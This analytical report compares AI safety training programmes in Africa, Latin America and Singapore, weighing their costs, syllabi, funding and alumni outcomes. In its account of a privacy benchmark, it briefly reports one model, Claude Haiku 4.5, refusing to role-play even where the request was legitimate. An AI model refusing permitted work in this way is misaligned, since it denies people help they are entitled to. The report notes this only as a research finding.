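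It would be unfair to expect a small charity to run this experiment at its first camp in a new country. But the charity could easily keep a list of near-miss applicants, and a funder supporting several camps could ask all the organizers to use the same questions.

### Cost, funding and closure

Condor Camp reported spending a total of $61,004 in South Africa, or $2,542 for each of the 24 participants, which is about two weeks' stipend at MATS. But the listed items add up to about $66,400, or $2,768 per participant. The first four items (venue and catering, travel, merchandise and photography, and contractors and speakers) come to $61,008, so the organisers may have left the later ones out of the total. The list does not include the Condor Initiative's permanent staff, whose time would raise the real cost.

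The organisers reported that the camp cost much less than planned. They had budgeted about $70,000, including the $8,000 in grants for students' projects, but their spending list does not include those grants. The omitted $8,000 accounts for nearly all of the difference between the budget and the stated total. If the organisers did drop the grants, students lost one of the main supports meant to help them continue after the first week, just as more of them were worrying about money.

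The camp's cost per result depends on what the students would have done without it. If the only result counted is the six students who founded university groups, and the camp gets full credit for all of them, it spent about $10,200 per founder. If three of them would have started a group anyway, it spent $20,300 per additional founder. A funder who does not know which is true cannot say whether the camp was good value.

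Little of the money came through the public appeal. The organisers asked for $25,000 on Manifund to supplement $50,000 from the Condor Initiative itself. Medina's Manifund account shows $656 received for the project. The initiative relied much more on Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which recommended $301,197 for the Brazilian programme in 2023. It recommended a further $652,465 the next year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2024).

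Condor Camp has since wound down, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the region's safety groups by a Brazilian researcher. The Condor Initiative does not seem to have announced the closure publicly, and the survey gives no specific reason for it. The survey does say that safety groups across the region have few senior people, have no permanent institutions behind them, and depend on one or two foreign funders. It estimates Open Philanthropy's support for such work in the region at roughly $800,000. That figure must be too low, because the two Condor grants alone total $953,662, so the groups' dependence on foreign funders may be greater than the survey suggests.

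A programme can close for lack of funding despite favourable survey results. Arkose, which gave career advice to machine learning professionals, spoke to 311 of them, and 78% said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. It closed because it lacked funding, as its staff explained in *Arkose is closing*.

The South African students could also turn to the camp's local partner, which had taken on more of the camp's operations after a member of the Condor team left and was still hosting research fellows in Cape Town in 2026.

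## ILINA: a seminar and research fellowship for Africans

The ILINA Program teaches young Africans about AI safety for twelve weeks and pays its fellows to spend several more months on a research project. It began in 2022 and reached its fifth edition in 2026. Its coordinator is Cecil Abungu, a doctoral student at Cambridge who has also lectured at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi, according to *Cecil Abungu*, a biography from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. ILINA works with its fellows for most of a year, whereas Condor Camp had a week with its students and then relied on others to keep in touch with them.

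### From several causes to one

ILINA's early interests were broader than AI. Open Philanthropy recommended a $294,000 grant to Abungu for a fellowship for advanced undergraduates and recent graduates in English-speaking Africa. The fellowship was on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly. The grant description does not mention ILINA, but the organiser, region and students match, so the fellowship was probably ILINA or the project that became it.

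ILINA Program (2024) still invited applications from people interested in animal welfare, pandemics and biological risk as well as AI. A year later, all the seminar's classes dealt with AI or research methods. ILINA now describes its purpose as helping Africans learn about, research and act on AI safety. Abungu's own work seems to have moved in a similar direction. CSER lists traditional African thought on the long-term future among his recent subjects. LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, probably the later biography, instead lists legal liability for highly capable AI.

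The narrower scope helps a small team, which can supervise ten projects on AI law much better than ten spread across farm animals, pandemics and machine learning.

### Getting in

The seminar is for undergraduates and recent graduates, who in 2024 could attend in Nairobi or join online from anywhere in Africa. The fellowship is for people who have finished a degree, or are about to, and want to try a research career. Fellows take the seminar first and then work on a project with a mentor. The terms have changed as follows:

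| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Mid-June to late August | April to June |
| Project | Early September to late November | August to November |
| Minimum project work | 20 hours a week | 20 hours a week |
| Payment to each fellow | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Subjects | AI governance, technical alignment, animal welfare, pandemics and biological risk | AI governance or technical AI safety |

The 2026 terms come from *Junior Research Fellowship*, an entry on an effective altruism opportunities board. The text is AI-generated and comes with a request to report mistakes, so small details may be wrong.

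The fellowship is mostly remote, with occasional in-person meetings. Fellows therefore do not need a visa or have to leave home, two obstacles that MATS applicants face. The part-time hours also leave time for study or some paid work, though hardly for a full-time job.

ILINA takes separate applications for the seminar and the fellowship. For the seminar, it looks for promising students and does not expect them to know the field. It runs online information sessions before the deadline. According to the ILINA Program's agenda, one in February 2026 included ten minutes on how to start a seminar application. In 2024, ILINA encouraged people to apply even if they were slightly unsure they were suitable.

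The fellowship requires more of applicants. In 2026, governance applicants needed a background in the social sciences or humanities, and technical applicants needed quantitative and Python programming skills. ILINA also expects applicants to think about a project in advance. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* offered research questions only as starting points for applicants to develop their own projects.

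Fellowship applications for 2026 closed on 27 February, but the seminar did not start until April, and in 2025 the classes on choosing a research question came near the end. Applicants therefore had to show some of the judgement the programme would later teach them. People who had taken the seminar in an earlier year, or had a supervisor at university, would have an advantage over equally able people who had neither. ILINA's written project tips may help, but much less than a supervisor would.

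### What the seminar teaches

The 2025 seminar ran from late May to early August, with classes on Fridays and Saturdays. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* starts with a week on what a computer is and how coding works, followed by a week on machine learning and neural networks. The required material for both weeks is short videos, followed by a practical demonstration in class. A law student with no technical training could keep up, but two weeks is far too short to prepare anyone for technical research.

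The next seven weeks cover AI governance. In week three, students ask how frontier AI might cause a catastrophe, why that would be morally bad and whether people exaggerate the danger. In week four, they study how AI companies structure themselves, what the companies promise to do as their models become more dangerous and whether to trust them, and the required reading includes an article about Google breaking its promises.

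Week five covers audits and evaluations and has the longest set reading, 78 pages of a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In week six, students discuss how much evidence governments need before they impose stricter rules, and who should supply it. Regulators could wait for proof that a model is harmful, or require the developer to make a "safety case", a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. The second approach puts most of the work on the developer, which could suit a government that has no testing laboratory.

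Week seven is about controlling the supply of advanced chips and the data used to train models. Week eight covers what developers should have to disclose about their data and models, and how far privacy, trade secrets and security justify withholding information. Week nine is about who is liable when AI causes harm. Students read about a Canadian passenger, Jake Moffatt, who sought a refund from Air Canada after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

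Students spend the last three weeks on research itself. They learn how to choose a main question and break it into smaller ones, judge whether they have enough evidence for an important claim, and write up and promote the result. In the final two weeks, exercises replace the required reading. Abungu advises students to read each text themselves before asking an AI model to summarise it, though he is happy for them to use AI to explain unfamiliar terms.

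ILINA also planned short optional talks after most classes, each by a different member of its team. Several covered topics that reading lists usually leave out, such as moving abroad for work, loneliness and the sacrifices a career requires. Abungu's talk was about how to think like the person assessing an application, which could be as useful as another article on chips to students who may have to compete for places in London or Berkeley.

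### Mostly American and European law

Abungu tells students that the seminar has no specific jurisdictional focus but will refer most often to the United States and the European Union. The seven governance weeks have 21 required items on the reading list, and none has a title that mentions Africa or the Global South. Three are selections from the EU's AI Act or a European Commission report. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care about Advanced AI*, by Abungu and colleagues, is only a suggested reading for week three, as is a newspaper article on the global AI divide for week seven.

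Abungu wrote both the syllabus and the paper, so this cannot be blamed on a foreign curriculum. He also made some non-African material optional. In week three, students ask whether fears about frontier AI are overstated, but a discussion featuring Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, two well-known critics of AI hype, is only suggested.

The choice makes sense because the companies that build frontier models are mainly American, and the EU has written the most detailed law about them. An African official who wants to regulate such a model will have to deal with both. Some of the questions, such as who should have to prove that a model is safe, matter as much in Kenya as in the EU.

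But busy students do the required reading and skip much of the rest. They could complete the seminar without reading why African countries in particular should care about advanced AI, or anything about how an African regulator might apply the lessons. Class discussion may fill some of the gap, since Abungu planned to return throughout the course to fairness and to how geopolitics limits the available options. Still, students tend to choose research questions from what they have read. If ILINA wants projects on African policy, some fellows will have to learn the background elsewhere.

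This would be easy to fix. Abungu could make his own paper required reading, and students in the liability week could work out how a Kenyan court would decide the Air Canada dispute.

The syllabus also gives reason to doubt that training people in new places will by itself bring in new concerns. ILINA and the Global Center on AI Governance both run African programmes, but ILINA's seminar has more in common with BlueDot's governance course than with the Global Center's.

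### A change in the research topics

African questions have a larger place in the fellowship. The topics for the fifth edition appear in ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, and a comparison with the 2025 list shows how ILINA's interests moved in a year:

| Subject | 2025 | Fifth edition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments in Africa and the Global South | How to make them more concerned about existential risk; how they could push AI development towards safety | What African AI policy should look like; how EU law will affect Global South countries |
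| Dangerous uses of AI | Preventing large-scale biological attacks | Testing models for misuse; mapping threats specific to the Global South |
| Law | Using existing law to prevent catastrophe | Applying existing law and liability to large-scale harm; protecting whistleblowers; regulating AI agents |

The 2025 list opened with a general collection of AI governance ideas and ended with an open invitation for any other strong project on preventing catastrophe. The 2026 list opens with African policymaking, and three of its seven areas are specifically about Africa or the Global South.

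More importantly, ILINA changed what it asks about these governments. In 2025, one of its questions was how to get them to worry more about existential risk, a question about persuasion that presupposes the researcher already knows what they should worry about. In 2026, ILINA wanted projects that turn test results, and new data on AI's effects in African countries, into policy recommendations. A fellow who collects such data might find that the most urgent problem is something other than existential risk, though the recommendations should still fit AI safety objectives.

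The topic on EU law makes better use of the seminar's European reading. Countries outside Europe often copy EU rules, or companies apply those rules everywhere, which is known as the Brussels effect. ILINA asks what a country should change when it borrows from the AI Act but has fewer regulators and different safety goals. A fellow who spent two weeks on the Act's articles would be better prepared to answer that question.

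Threat modelling most directly addresses whether the field has missed anything. A researcher traces the steps by which a harm could come about, so that someone can interrupt them. ILINA looks for harms that are specifically relevant to the Global South and would not occur without frontier AI. Election rumours in a local language would fail the second condition if people could spread them just as well without a frontier model. The work is mainly theoretical, based on published literature and expert interviews, so it can suggest that a danger is plausible but not establish how likely it is.

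The misuse tests are more practical. Fellows design and run evaluations of persuasion, surveillance and censorship, biological and chemical hazards, or misuse in areas such as healthcare. ILINA seeks social scientists with some interest in quantitative methods for this work.

All of this is evidence of what ILINA hoped to support. Fellows may have chosen the general topics, such as AI agents or whistleblowing, which someone could study just as well in London.

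### What alumni did, and what ILINA has published

In its 2024 call, the ILINA Program said that alumni had gone on to the GovAI research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme run by Animal Advocacy Africa. It did not say how many alumni had joined each one, or how many people had taken part in ILINA by then. One GovAI fellow would be a much more impressive result from a group of five than from a group of a hundred.

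The GovAI fellowship is the strongest evidence of the three because it is an established research programme that draws applicants from many countries. Abungu was an adviser to the AI Futures Fellowship, according to CSER, so alumni who went there may have benefited from his connections. Programmes can legitimately offer introductions, especially to people who know nobody in the field, but these make a placement weaker independent evidence of the quality of the training. The third programme helps people work on animal welfare and has little to do with AI safety.

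In a later appeal on Manifund, ILINA claimed a good record of helping Africans start work on existential risk from AI, join top fellowships and get jobs at leading AI governance organisations. The appeal does not name the people or the organisations. If the claim is accurate, the results have improved since 2024, when the call mentioned fellowships and training but no jobs. As with Condor Camp, some of these alumni might have entered the field anyway.

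ILINA's publications are easier to check. Its home page links to two pieces from Brookings, an American think tank, on building African capacity for AI safety and on open-access AI, and two from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada on why Global South countries should care about advanced AI. ILINA has also produced a paper on evaluations designed for African conditions. This is a respectable output for a small programme, and it shows that ILINA does research as well as teaching it. But work by Abungu and his colleagues is only indirect evidence about the training. The share of fellows who finish and publish their projects would be a better measure.

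### Raising the stipend to $12,000

ILINA raised its payment to fellows from $3,500 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2026, but extended the project period from about three months to four. At 20 hours a week, the pay comes to roughly $14 an hour in both years, not counting seminar time.

On Manifund, ILINA asked for money to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with other fellowships in the field, and to cover conference travel and shared workspaces. Over the 2026 project period, $12,000 would be about $34 an hour. MATS pays $5,000 a month, or about $29 an hour for a 40-hour week, but also provides housing and meals, so the two would be broadly comparable.

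The appeal was still $79,950 short of its goal, enough to pay for more than six of the new stipends. Some money had come in. Abungu thanked a supporter and asked how to send the funds to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the American charity that handles ILINA's grants. Another commenter, Tzu Kit Chan, called the project a bet on its founder. The 2026 fellowship was advertised at $5,000, so ILINA had not secured the increase when it invited applications.

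ILINA has done much better with a large donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation that Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, give ILINA $369,000 for general support. Evaluators estimate how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator. ILINA's recommendation was larger than the $289,000 for MATS, though MATS is a much bigger programme with other funders. It was about 1% of the $34.3 million recommended in the round, and the fund warns that some recommendations may not become grants.

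General support has to pay for staff and teaching as well as fellows, so a large grant does not determine what the stipend should be. The money for one $12,000 stipend could fund two $5,000 stipends, with $2,000 left. The higher stipend is worth paying if good candidates now turn ILINA down or take other work that reduces their research time. If they would come for $5,000 anyway, ILINA could train more people by keeping the current stipend, provided it can find them mentors. It could learn a good deal by asking everyone who declines a place why.

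## The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship brought ten people from eight countries to Cape Town for three months, from January to April 2026, whereas ILINA trains Africans, mostly through remote work. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme with foreign money and mostly foreign mentors. The organisers wanted to get good research from the fellows and to turn Cape Town into a lasting centre for AI safety.

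### How Cape Town got a safety group

An early step was a 2023 workshop at IndabaX South Africa, the national offshoot of the Deep Learning Indaba. A local group, AI Safety Cape Town, then looked after Condor Camp's students and later became AI Safety South Africa. It taught courses and did technical work. Its founder, Leo Hyams, led a team of four that completed four "bounties" for the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays outsiders for finished pieces of work.

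Two grants from outside South Africa followed, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy gave $117,000 for general support, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave $134,000 for research on the science of evaluations, or how to make tests of AI models more reliable. The institute's grant is better evidence of research ability because it paid for specific work and came from a body that runs such tests itself.

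The group seems to have changed its name again, from *AI Safety South Africa* to *Cape Institute for Safe AI*. Its donation page has replaced the old name with the new one but kept the same description, and one fellow uses the new name when thanking the group for coordinating the fellowship.

### What the fellows came to study

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people with different aims can work together, and how to prevent harmful conflict or collusion between them. Two shops' pricing programs, for example, might each follow instructions and still learn to keep prices high together. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, funds research on groups of AI agents, or groups of several people and at least one agent. It is much less interested in cases where everyone already wants the same thing.

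The Cooperative AI Foundation paid for part of the fellowship and oversaw the research. The foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes how it had already supported junior researchers through MATS and PIBBSS, a programme that brings people from fields such as biology and philosophy into AI safety. AI Safety South Africa borrowed PIBBSS's fellowship format for the new location, and the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative was the local academic partner.

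More than 1,000 people applied. The organisers accepted about one in a hundred, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. This rate is lower than that of MATS, which may mean that the fellowship was harder to enter or that many unsuitable people applied. The UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) invited people at any career stage, including outstanding undergraduates, and offered flights from anywhere in the world.

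Each fellow had an established researcher as a mentor. The foundation names eight mentors, from Google DeepMind, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere. Research managers in Cape Town gave fellows guidance, project support and career advice. One of them, Claude Formanek, was a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town who had already published at leading conferences. Having someone like him on site matters when a mentor is abroad, because a fellow whose experiment fails can't always wait for the next call.

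### What it cost

The organisers estimated that each fellow would cost about $20,500, or $205,000 for ten. They published the budget as percentages, which come to these amounts:

| Item | Share | Per fellow | Ten fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 | $94,300 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 | $20,500 |
| Meals, retreat, office space and memorabilia | 10% | $2,050 | $20,500 |
| Research managers | 9% | $1,845 | $18,450 |
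| Fee to the charity that holds the money | 8% | $1,640 | $16,400 |
| Reserve | 6% | $1,230 | $12,300 |
| Travel | 5% | $1,025 | $10,250 |
| Other overheads | 4% | $820 | $8,200 |
| Computing | 2% | $410 | $4,100 |

This was a plan, and the actual cost per fellow may have been higher. The organisers hoped for 12 to 15 fellows, and if fewer came, fixed costs such as a research manager's salary would be split among fewer people.

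The Cape Town fellowship was cheap compared with MATS. MATS's terms for autumn 2026 would give a fellow $15,000 in stipend and up to $24,000 for computing over three months, before any spending on housing or staff. Most of the difference comes from computing, which has little to do with where the fellows live. The Cape Town budget included $410 per fellow for computing, though Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, also supplied computing power. Cape Town's stipend was also lower, at $3,000 a month, and that is easier to attribute to the city because fellows can live on less there.

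The organisers had money for six fellows when they launched their public appeal. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had given $30,000 and the Cooperative AI Foundation had pledged $100,000, so they needed roughly another $75,000 to fund ten. The appeal raised little of it. Manifund's *Leo Hyams* page lists a withdrawal of $2,530, about an eighth of the cost of one fellow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed, but the Cooperative AI Foundation does not give the amount.

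### Sending an AI agent to deliberate for you

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on behalf of their users. Citizens' assemblies, in which a few dozen people work through a difficult issue together, are slow and expensive. An agent that represents its user accurately could take part in far more discussions than the user has time for.

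An agent interviews its user and records what it learns in a written memory. It checks the open discussions at intervals set by the user, joins those it judges it has enough information for, and writes an opinion. Agents can also propose statements that the whole group might accept. Every agent ranks the proposals, and the site applies the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares proposals in pairs and can find an overall winner even when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the site recalculates the result.

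*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. The agents tended to sound alike. On a scale where 1 means almost identical in meaning, opinions written without a new interview on the topic had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for those written after one. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions, so the language model's own tendencies may have been overriding the user's views.

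The comparison is suggestive at best, because 766 opinions were written without an interview and only 33 after one. People willing to be interviewed may also have already held more unusual views.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Low and Duys explain in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that they had treated revision as an afterthought but came to regard it as the most important part. If nobody checks the agents' opinions, a discussion can appear to include many people when it mostly reflects the company that built the model. The fellows could make this useful finding only because they tested the system with real users.

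They also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. They concluded that agents were most likely to recognise statements made with the site's own method as theirs, while a policymaker could most easily act on those from one model asked to "be specific". The size of this trade-off depends heavily on which model judges on the agents' behalf. With a GPT model, the site's statements beat a plain summary 62% of the time, and the specific ones did so only 26% of the time. With a Claude model, the figures were 93% and 87%. The test covered ten discussions, and no human users rated the statements.

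The paper has a page on the website of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, under the title *HABERMOLT*.

### When should an agent share a secret?

Omer Ebead presented a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for whether AI agents can identify when to share private information. A later paper on the same problem, *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), starts from the idea that privacy depends on the setting. A home address is not secret in itself, but only some people have a reason to know it.

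They had language models play two characters in a text conversation, one holding private information and the other trying to get it. Take a customer's home address on a shopping site:

| What is going on | Who asks for the address | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Customers are comparing laptops | Another customer | Withhold |
| Customers are comparing laptops | A customer who works for a courier firm | Withhold |
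| The customer has bought something that needs delivering | The shop's marketing staff | Withhold |
| The customer has bought something that needs delivering | The delivery team | Share |

Including a case where sharing is right prevents a model from getting a perfect score by refusing every request, which would make it useless to anyone waiting for a parcel.

In the basic set-up, the models never gave information to a stranger with no reason to have it, and always gave it to the right person when it was needed. They erred most often when the need was real but the wrong person asked, as with the marketing staff. All four models Ebead and colleagues compared made this mistake. In one scenario, a billing office needed a student's bank details to pay a refund, but a fellow student asked for them. The researchers described the office's requirement in three ways, and the models disclosed the account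 number with all three descriptions.

The characters' personalities also affected how well they protected information. The researchers gave some characters memories of trusting others, and one of these handed over a bank account number during a chat about weather data. Characters with sceptical memories protected information better but sometimes refused people who were entitled to it. A fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined to play the characters at all, even in a scenario where a university employee had a legitimate reason to ask.

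The pattern resembles real fraud, in which a scammer exploits something the victim really does need to do. The perfect scores call for more caution because the samples were small. The main experiments used 36 scenarios, apparently with three runs of each. If the researchers divided the scenarios equally among the four situations, each perfect score is based on 27 conversations, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 12%.

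Akash Kundu, another fellow, worked on similarity-based cooperation. Two agents may be tempted to cheat each other even though both would do better by cooperating. If each knows that the other reasons much as it does, it can expect the other to make the same choice, so cooperation becomes the sensible option.

### Does this build African capacity?

The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. The foundation does not say how many came from each country, but six of the eight are outside Africa, so between two and four fellows came from Africa. None of the eight mentors it names works at an African institution; seven are at organisations in North America or Europe, and one is in Singapore.

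The organisers could probably have filled the fellowship, whose applicants, they say, included Africans who had published at leading AI conferences, with Africans alone. They chose a mixed group because they wanted an international network with Cape Town at its centre. This has some value for the African fellows, since a colleague from Stanford or Zurich can later provide an introduction or a reference. But giving places to people who could easily have gone to London or Berkeley leaves fewer for African applicants.

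The research topics were not especially African either. TimesLIVE's *Innovate Africa* (2025), a South African news feature, described Hyams's group as asking how AI can serve people on a continent with urgent social and economic needs. There is local interest in that question, as *Reading Group & Discussion*, the page for an evening event in Cape Town, called AI's effect on the Global South a common concern in its community. But the privacy study used only English conversations, and its examples include American immigration, a Norwegian weather station and an Australian tax number. Researchers in London could have done the same study. Ebead and colleagues acknowledge that people may share information differently in other languages. A version of the study about mobile-money fraud, using conversations in Swahili or isiZulu, would make much better use of an African base.

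The organisers make three main arguments for Cape Town in their appeal. The first is that it offers a good life at a lower price than British and American centres. That is probably true, and it lets a funder support more researchers for the same money, but the saving helps Africans only if some of the extra places go to them. A funder who cared only about training Africans would have to divide the planned $205,000 among two to four people, at $51,000 to $103,000 each. ILINA pays a fellow $5,000 for part-time work. The comparison is harsh, since the Cooperative AI Foundation was also paying for research and ILINA's figure leaves out staff costs, but it shows how much the cost per African trained depends on who gets the places.

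Their second argument is that Cape Town suits researchers who face strict visa rules elsewhere. This is plausible for some nationalities in the group but irrelevant to others, since a Sudanese researcher is far more likely to need the alternative than a Swiss one. The organisers have not reported how many fellows had trouble getting visas for Britain or the United States, or how many applicants could not get into South Africa. Applications for the January start closed around the beginning of October, so successful applicants had no more time to arrange a visa than MATS fellows do.

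The strongest argument for the fellowship is its connection to local universities. The organisers hoped to meet a growing demand for safety researchers at the universities of Cape Town, the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. During the fellowship, AI Safety South Africa and Stellenbosch's Policy Innovation Lab held a joint workshop where researchers presented work on AI safety and governance. More than 80 guests came to the closing event at the University of Cape Town. Jonathan Shock leads that university's AI Initiative and helps lead its African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, so the fellowship's contacts could last beyond the programme.

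The papers' author lists are some of the best evidence for these ties. Formanek, a Cape Town doctoral student, is an author of both the Habermolt and the privacy papers, and so gained experience guiding projects alongside researchers from MIT and Google DeepMind. If he goes on to supervise others, he may be more useful to the city than several fellows who return home. Ebead's case is also encouraging, because he was studying in South Africa and became the lead author of a paper with a DeepMind researcher. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences deserves part of the credit, since it brought him to the country for his master's degree.

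In its account of the fellowship, the foundation doesn't mention any new jobs, doctoral places or courses at the three universities, or where the fellows went next. By July 2026 it was listing both Low and Duys as senior software engineers at Change.org, the petitions website, and as cofounders of Habermolt. They may well continue their research, but neither is listed as having a job at an African institution.

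Cape Town has at least attracted a second international programme. PIBBSS planned to bring about 20 researchers there from November 2026 to February 2027 and pay them the same $3,000 a month. It aimed the programme mainly at people who have a doctorate or are working towards one, and accepted applications from every country, so Africans may again be a minority. PIBBSS matches fellows with mentors during the interviews, which gives it a chance to recruit supervisors from Cape Town or Stellenbosch.

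## Placement abroad, remote mentoring and a centre in Singapore

The Cape Town fellowship gathered its fellows in one city but relied mostly on mentors from abroad. Organisers elsewhere have tried other ways of connecting beginners with experienced researchers. Impact Academy, which runs fellowships for technically able people from any country, offered to place fellows at established safety organisations. A group in Latin America planned the LATAM Research Fellowship, in which mentors would meet their students for an hour a week without anyone having to move. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) invited researchers from Asia and the West to spend an autumn working together in Singapore.

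The terms below come mainly from Impact Academy's *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!*, SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open* and the Latin American organisers' public plan.

| | Impact Academy | LATAM Research Fellowship | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 to 6 months, full time | 12 weeks, with one meeting a week | 21 September to 4 December 2026, full time |
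| Intended fellows | People from anywhere with a strong background in programming and machine learning | Latin American students and professionals who know the basics | Researchers with a record of strong technical work |
| Support | Salary, living expenses, research costs and coaching | Mentoring and administrative help | S$5,000 a month, housing, travel, a mentor, a research manager and up to US$30,000 of computing per project |
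| Number of fellows | Not published | Not set; the organisers wanted seven mentors | Not published |
| Where fellows came from and went | Not published | No known fellows | Origins not published; too early for outcomes |

### Impact Academy: a job inside an established team

Impact Academy wanted people who could already do technical work. Opportunities for Africans, a website that lists scholarships and training, gave examples of evidence: a machine learning paper as first author, more than a year of software engineering at a leading technology firm, or a score in the top 1% of a standardised science or mathematics exam. Selection took another four to six weeks after the first application. Impact Academy also offered a free boot camp in AI safety and help preparing for interviews.

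Selecting by exam score helps outsiders because a score does not depend on knowing anyone. If a million students sit the same exam, 10,000 reach the top 1%, and most of those will never have met a safety researcher. The other criteria are less open. For example, a year's experience at a leading technology firm is far easier to get in Bangalore than in Kathmandu. Impact Academy encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every condition.

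It also promised $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate, which is two-fifths of what ILINA pays a fellow for a project. The organisers evidently thought good candidates existed but were hard to find.

The partners included the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the research group FAR.AI, the company Conjecture and the UK's AI Security Institute. andpurpose.world's *Call for Grant Applications* also named Mila in Montreal, and said that all the placements were in the United States, Britain or Canada. The main attraction was the chance of a permanent job. An employer learns much more from watching someone work for four months than from references or an interview. Impact Academy told applicants that those who did well would have "reliable opportunities" to stay on, but did not say how many jobs its partners expected to offer.

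Placements abroad depend on visas. If a fellow's visa was late, Impact Academy planned to let them work from a shared office at one of the world's AI safety hubs. It did not say publicly what it would do if the visa was refused. A shared office in Britain would help an Indian fellow waiting for an American visa, but only if they could enter Britain. They would also lose much of the daily contact that justified the placement.

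One reader of the announcement asked whether the programme was reputable. Another complained that the announcement read like advertising, exaggerated the standing of some partners and left unclear whether the work concerned existential risk or nearer-term problems such as bias. Impact Academy replied that staff at the partner organisations had shared the call themselves, but conceded that it should have been more careful with the word "leading" and clearer about its scope. Such vagueness is hardest on applicants far from the field, who have nobody to ask whether an offer is worth months of their time.

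The selection process probably ran, since some of Condor Camp's South African participants applied and passed a first screening. But neither Impact Academy nor its partners seem to have published the number of fellows placed, their home countries or their later jobs, so it is unclear whether the placements went as planned.

Impact Academy had already backed a version that required much less travel. Axiom Futures, an Indian group it incubated, launched a two-month pilot fellowship in June 2024. Fellows had housing and an office in Bangalore, mentors from established safety organisations and a paid week in London. A week is long enough to meet possible employers and collaborators without emigrating. Axiom Futures' *Launching Applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* also announced a course of eight to ten weeks that summer, mainly for Indians at home and abroad. Including Indians abroad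 made sense because some could later supervise people in India.

### The LATAM Research Fellowship: mentors without travel

The Latin American organisers believed their region had plenty of able people but few ways into the established programmes. They planned to recruit five mentors for governance and two for alignment. Each mentor would design a project, choose the students and lead them as a team.

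Under the plan, a mentor would hold twelve one-hour meetings and spend some time reading drafts. A busy researcher in London might agree to that without consulting an employer. However, it is very little supervision, especially as the whole team would have to share each hour.

The organisers promised to look beyond traditional credentials, but this conflicted with their decision to let mentors select students by their own criteria. A mentor with one hour a week has good reason to choose the applicant who needs the least help, usually someone with a published paper or a degree from a well-known university. The organisers could have reduced the problem by giving every applicant a short research task and showing mentors the applicants' work before their CVs.

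Their plan mentioned neither a stipend nor money for computing. They treated mentors and contacts as the scarce resources and left students to find the time and money themselves. That might be enough for a governance project, but an alignment project would have been much harder without computing, and people with jobs or children would have struggled with either kind of project.

The fellowship may never have run. There is no public sign that it did, and when the organisers announced it, they called it an early-stage idea and were still looking for mentors.

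A similar programme, Carreras con Impacto, shows that the idea was workable. It gave Latin American students 14 weeks of mentoring on problems including AI, nuclear conflict and biosecurity. Students worked at least 10 hours a week and had to finish with a report and a specific product. Ana Sofía Jimenez wrote about what Latin America could learn from the European Union on protecting biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, from misuse by AI. Fernando Avalos worked on reproducing an interpretability method that breaks a language model's internal activity into simpler parts. He was later accepted by ML4Good and cofounded a Colombian AI safety group.

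Carreras con Impacto chose to highlight Avalos, so he is probably not typical. Still, his case shows that someone can get useful training and then start something in the region. Such people also have more local groups to join than they did a few years ago. AI Safety México, for example, ran its part of a 2026 hackathon in Mérida and Guadalajara at the same time, with other participants joining remotely.

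### Singapore: a meeting place for East and West

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) began as a shared office and events space. At its launch, members of three safety research organisations, Truthful AI, FAR.AI and Apart Research, gave short talks, and SASH recorded 112 attendees. Fellows would therefore already have some people in the city to talk to about AI safety.

The fellowship has a more diplomatic aim than the other two. According to HeySuccess' *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, the organisers want researchers from the East and the West to form relationships that will support cooperation across borders. Fellows also learn to turn technical results into policy recommendations. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, is an adviser.

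The mentors' institutions give a better idea of what "East" means. The Eastern ones include Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China, the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the National University of Singapore. The Western ones include Oxford, FAR.AI and Lucid Computing, and other mentors work on the *International AI Safety Report*. None of the named institutions is in India, Indonesia, Vietnam or the Philippines. SASH said it would add more mentors, but the first list mainly connects China with Britain and the United States, where companies and governments already have the most influence over frontier AI.

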